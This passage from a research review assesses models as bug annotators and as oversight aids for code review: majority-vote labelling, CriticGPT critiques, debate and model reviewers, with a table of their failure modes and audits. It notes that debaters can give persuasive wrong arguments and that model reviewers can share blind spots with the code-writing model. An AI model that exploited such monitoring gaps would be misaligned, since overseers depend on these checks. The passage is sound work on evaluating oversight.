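Models can already do some annotation nearly as well as people. To score their benchmark, Yang and colleagues had three models decide by majority vote whether a comment described the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, the vote agreed almost perfectly with human judgement (kappa 0.89). Kappa was lower when a model labelled how severe a bug was (0.64) or whether it was visible in the change (0.68).

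Comparing a comment with a written description of a bug is easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code has one. Much of the other evidence for model annotators also comes from easier tasks. Zhang and Chen's agent started from an existing repair, and the model in *CheckerBench* answered narrow questions about particular warnings. These results support using models to match reports to seeded bugs, which takes a lot of work in any large trial. They don't justify accepting a model's "safe" label for a long program with no known history.

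A model can also help people decide which human labels to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique confirmed a serious problem 24 per cent of the time. A second contractor working without critiques found a serious problem in only 6 per cent of answers that had been rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't code, and the critiques may have swayed some reviewers, but rechecking flagged labels first looks like a better use of time than rechecking at random.

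Before replacing annotators with a model, researchers should test both on the same programs, some with seeded bugs and some without bugs, at several lengths. They should also compare the model's errors with the annotators' bug by bug, because a model that misses slightly more bugs than a person can still be a valuable second reader if it misses different ones.

### Choosing a kind of help

| Kind of help | Faults it can find | Errors it can add | Longest code tested | How to audit it |
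|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Faults inside one part; no clear gain in bugs found | Misses faults between parts; false alarms add up if nobody confirms them | About 100 changed lines in a 3,000-line program, with people | Seed bugs whose halves fall in different parts, and compare with annotators who see everything |
| Written critiques | Faults that the critic mentions, including some that people overlook | Invented bugs; less searching outside the critic's list | 528 lines, with people; a few dozen lines for CriticGPT | Let people review first; plant false comments and leave out known bugs |
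| Debate | Faults that an honest debater knows about and can reduce to a step the judge understands | Persuasive wrong arguments; agreement on a plausible answer when both debaters are wrong | Single functions, in small pilots with people | Compare with one adviser and with no help; include bugs that neither debater knows about |
| Model reviewers | Mostly faults visible in the change; fewer that depend on the rest of the project | An unknown number of false alarms; blind spots shared with the model that wrote the code; overreliance by people | Pull requests with a median of 189 changed lines, in projects of up to 100,000 files or more, without people | Seed bugs in real changes, include sound changes, and have people investigate a random sample that the model passed |
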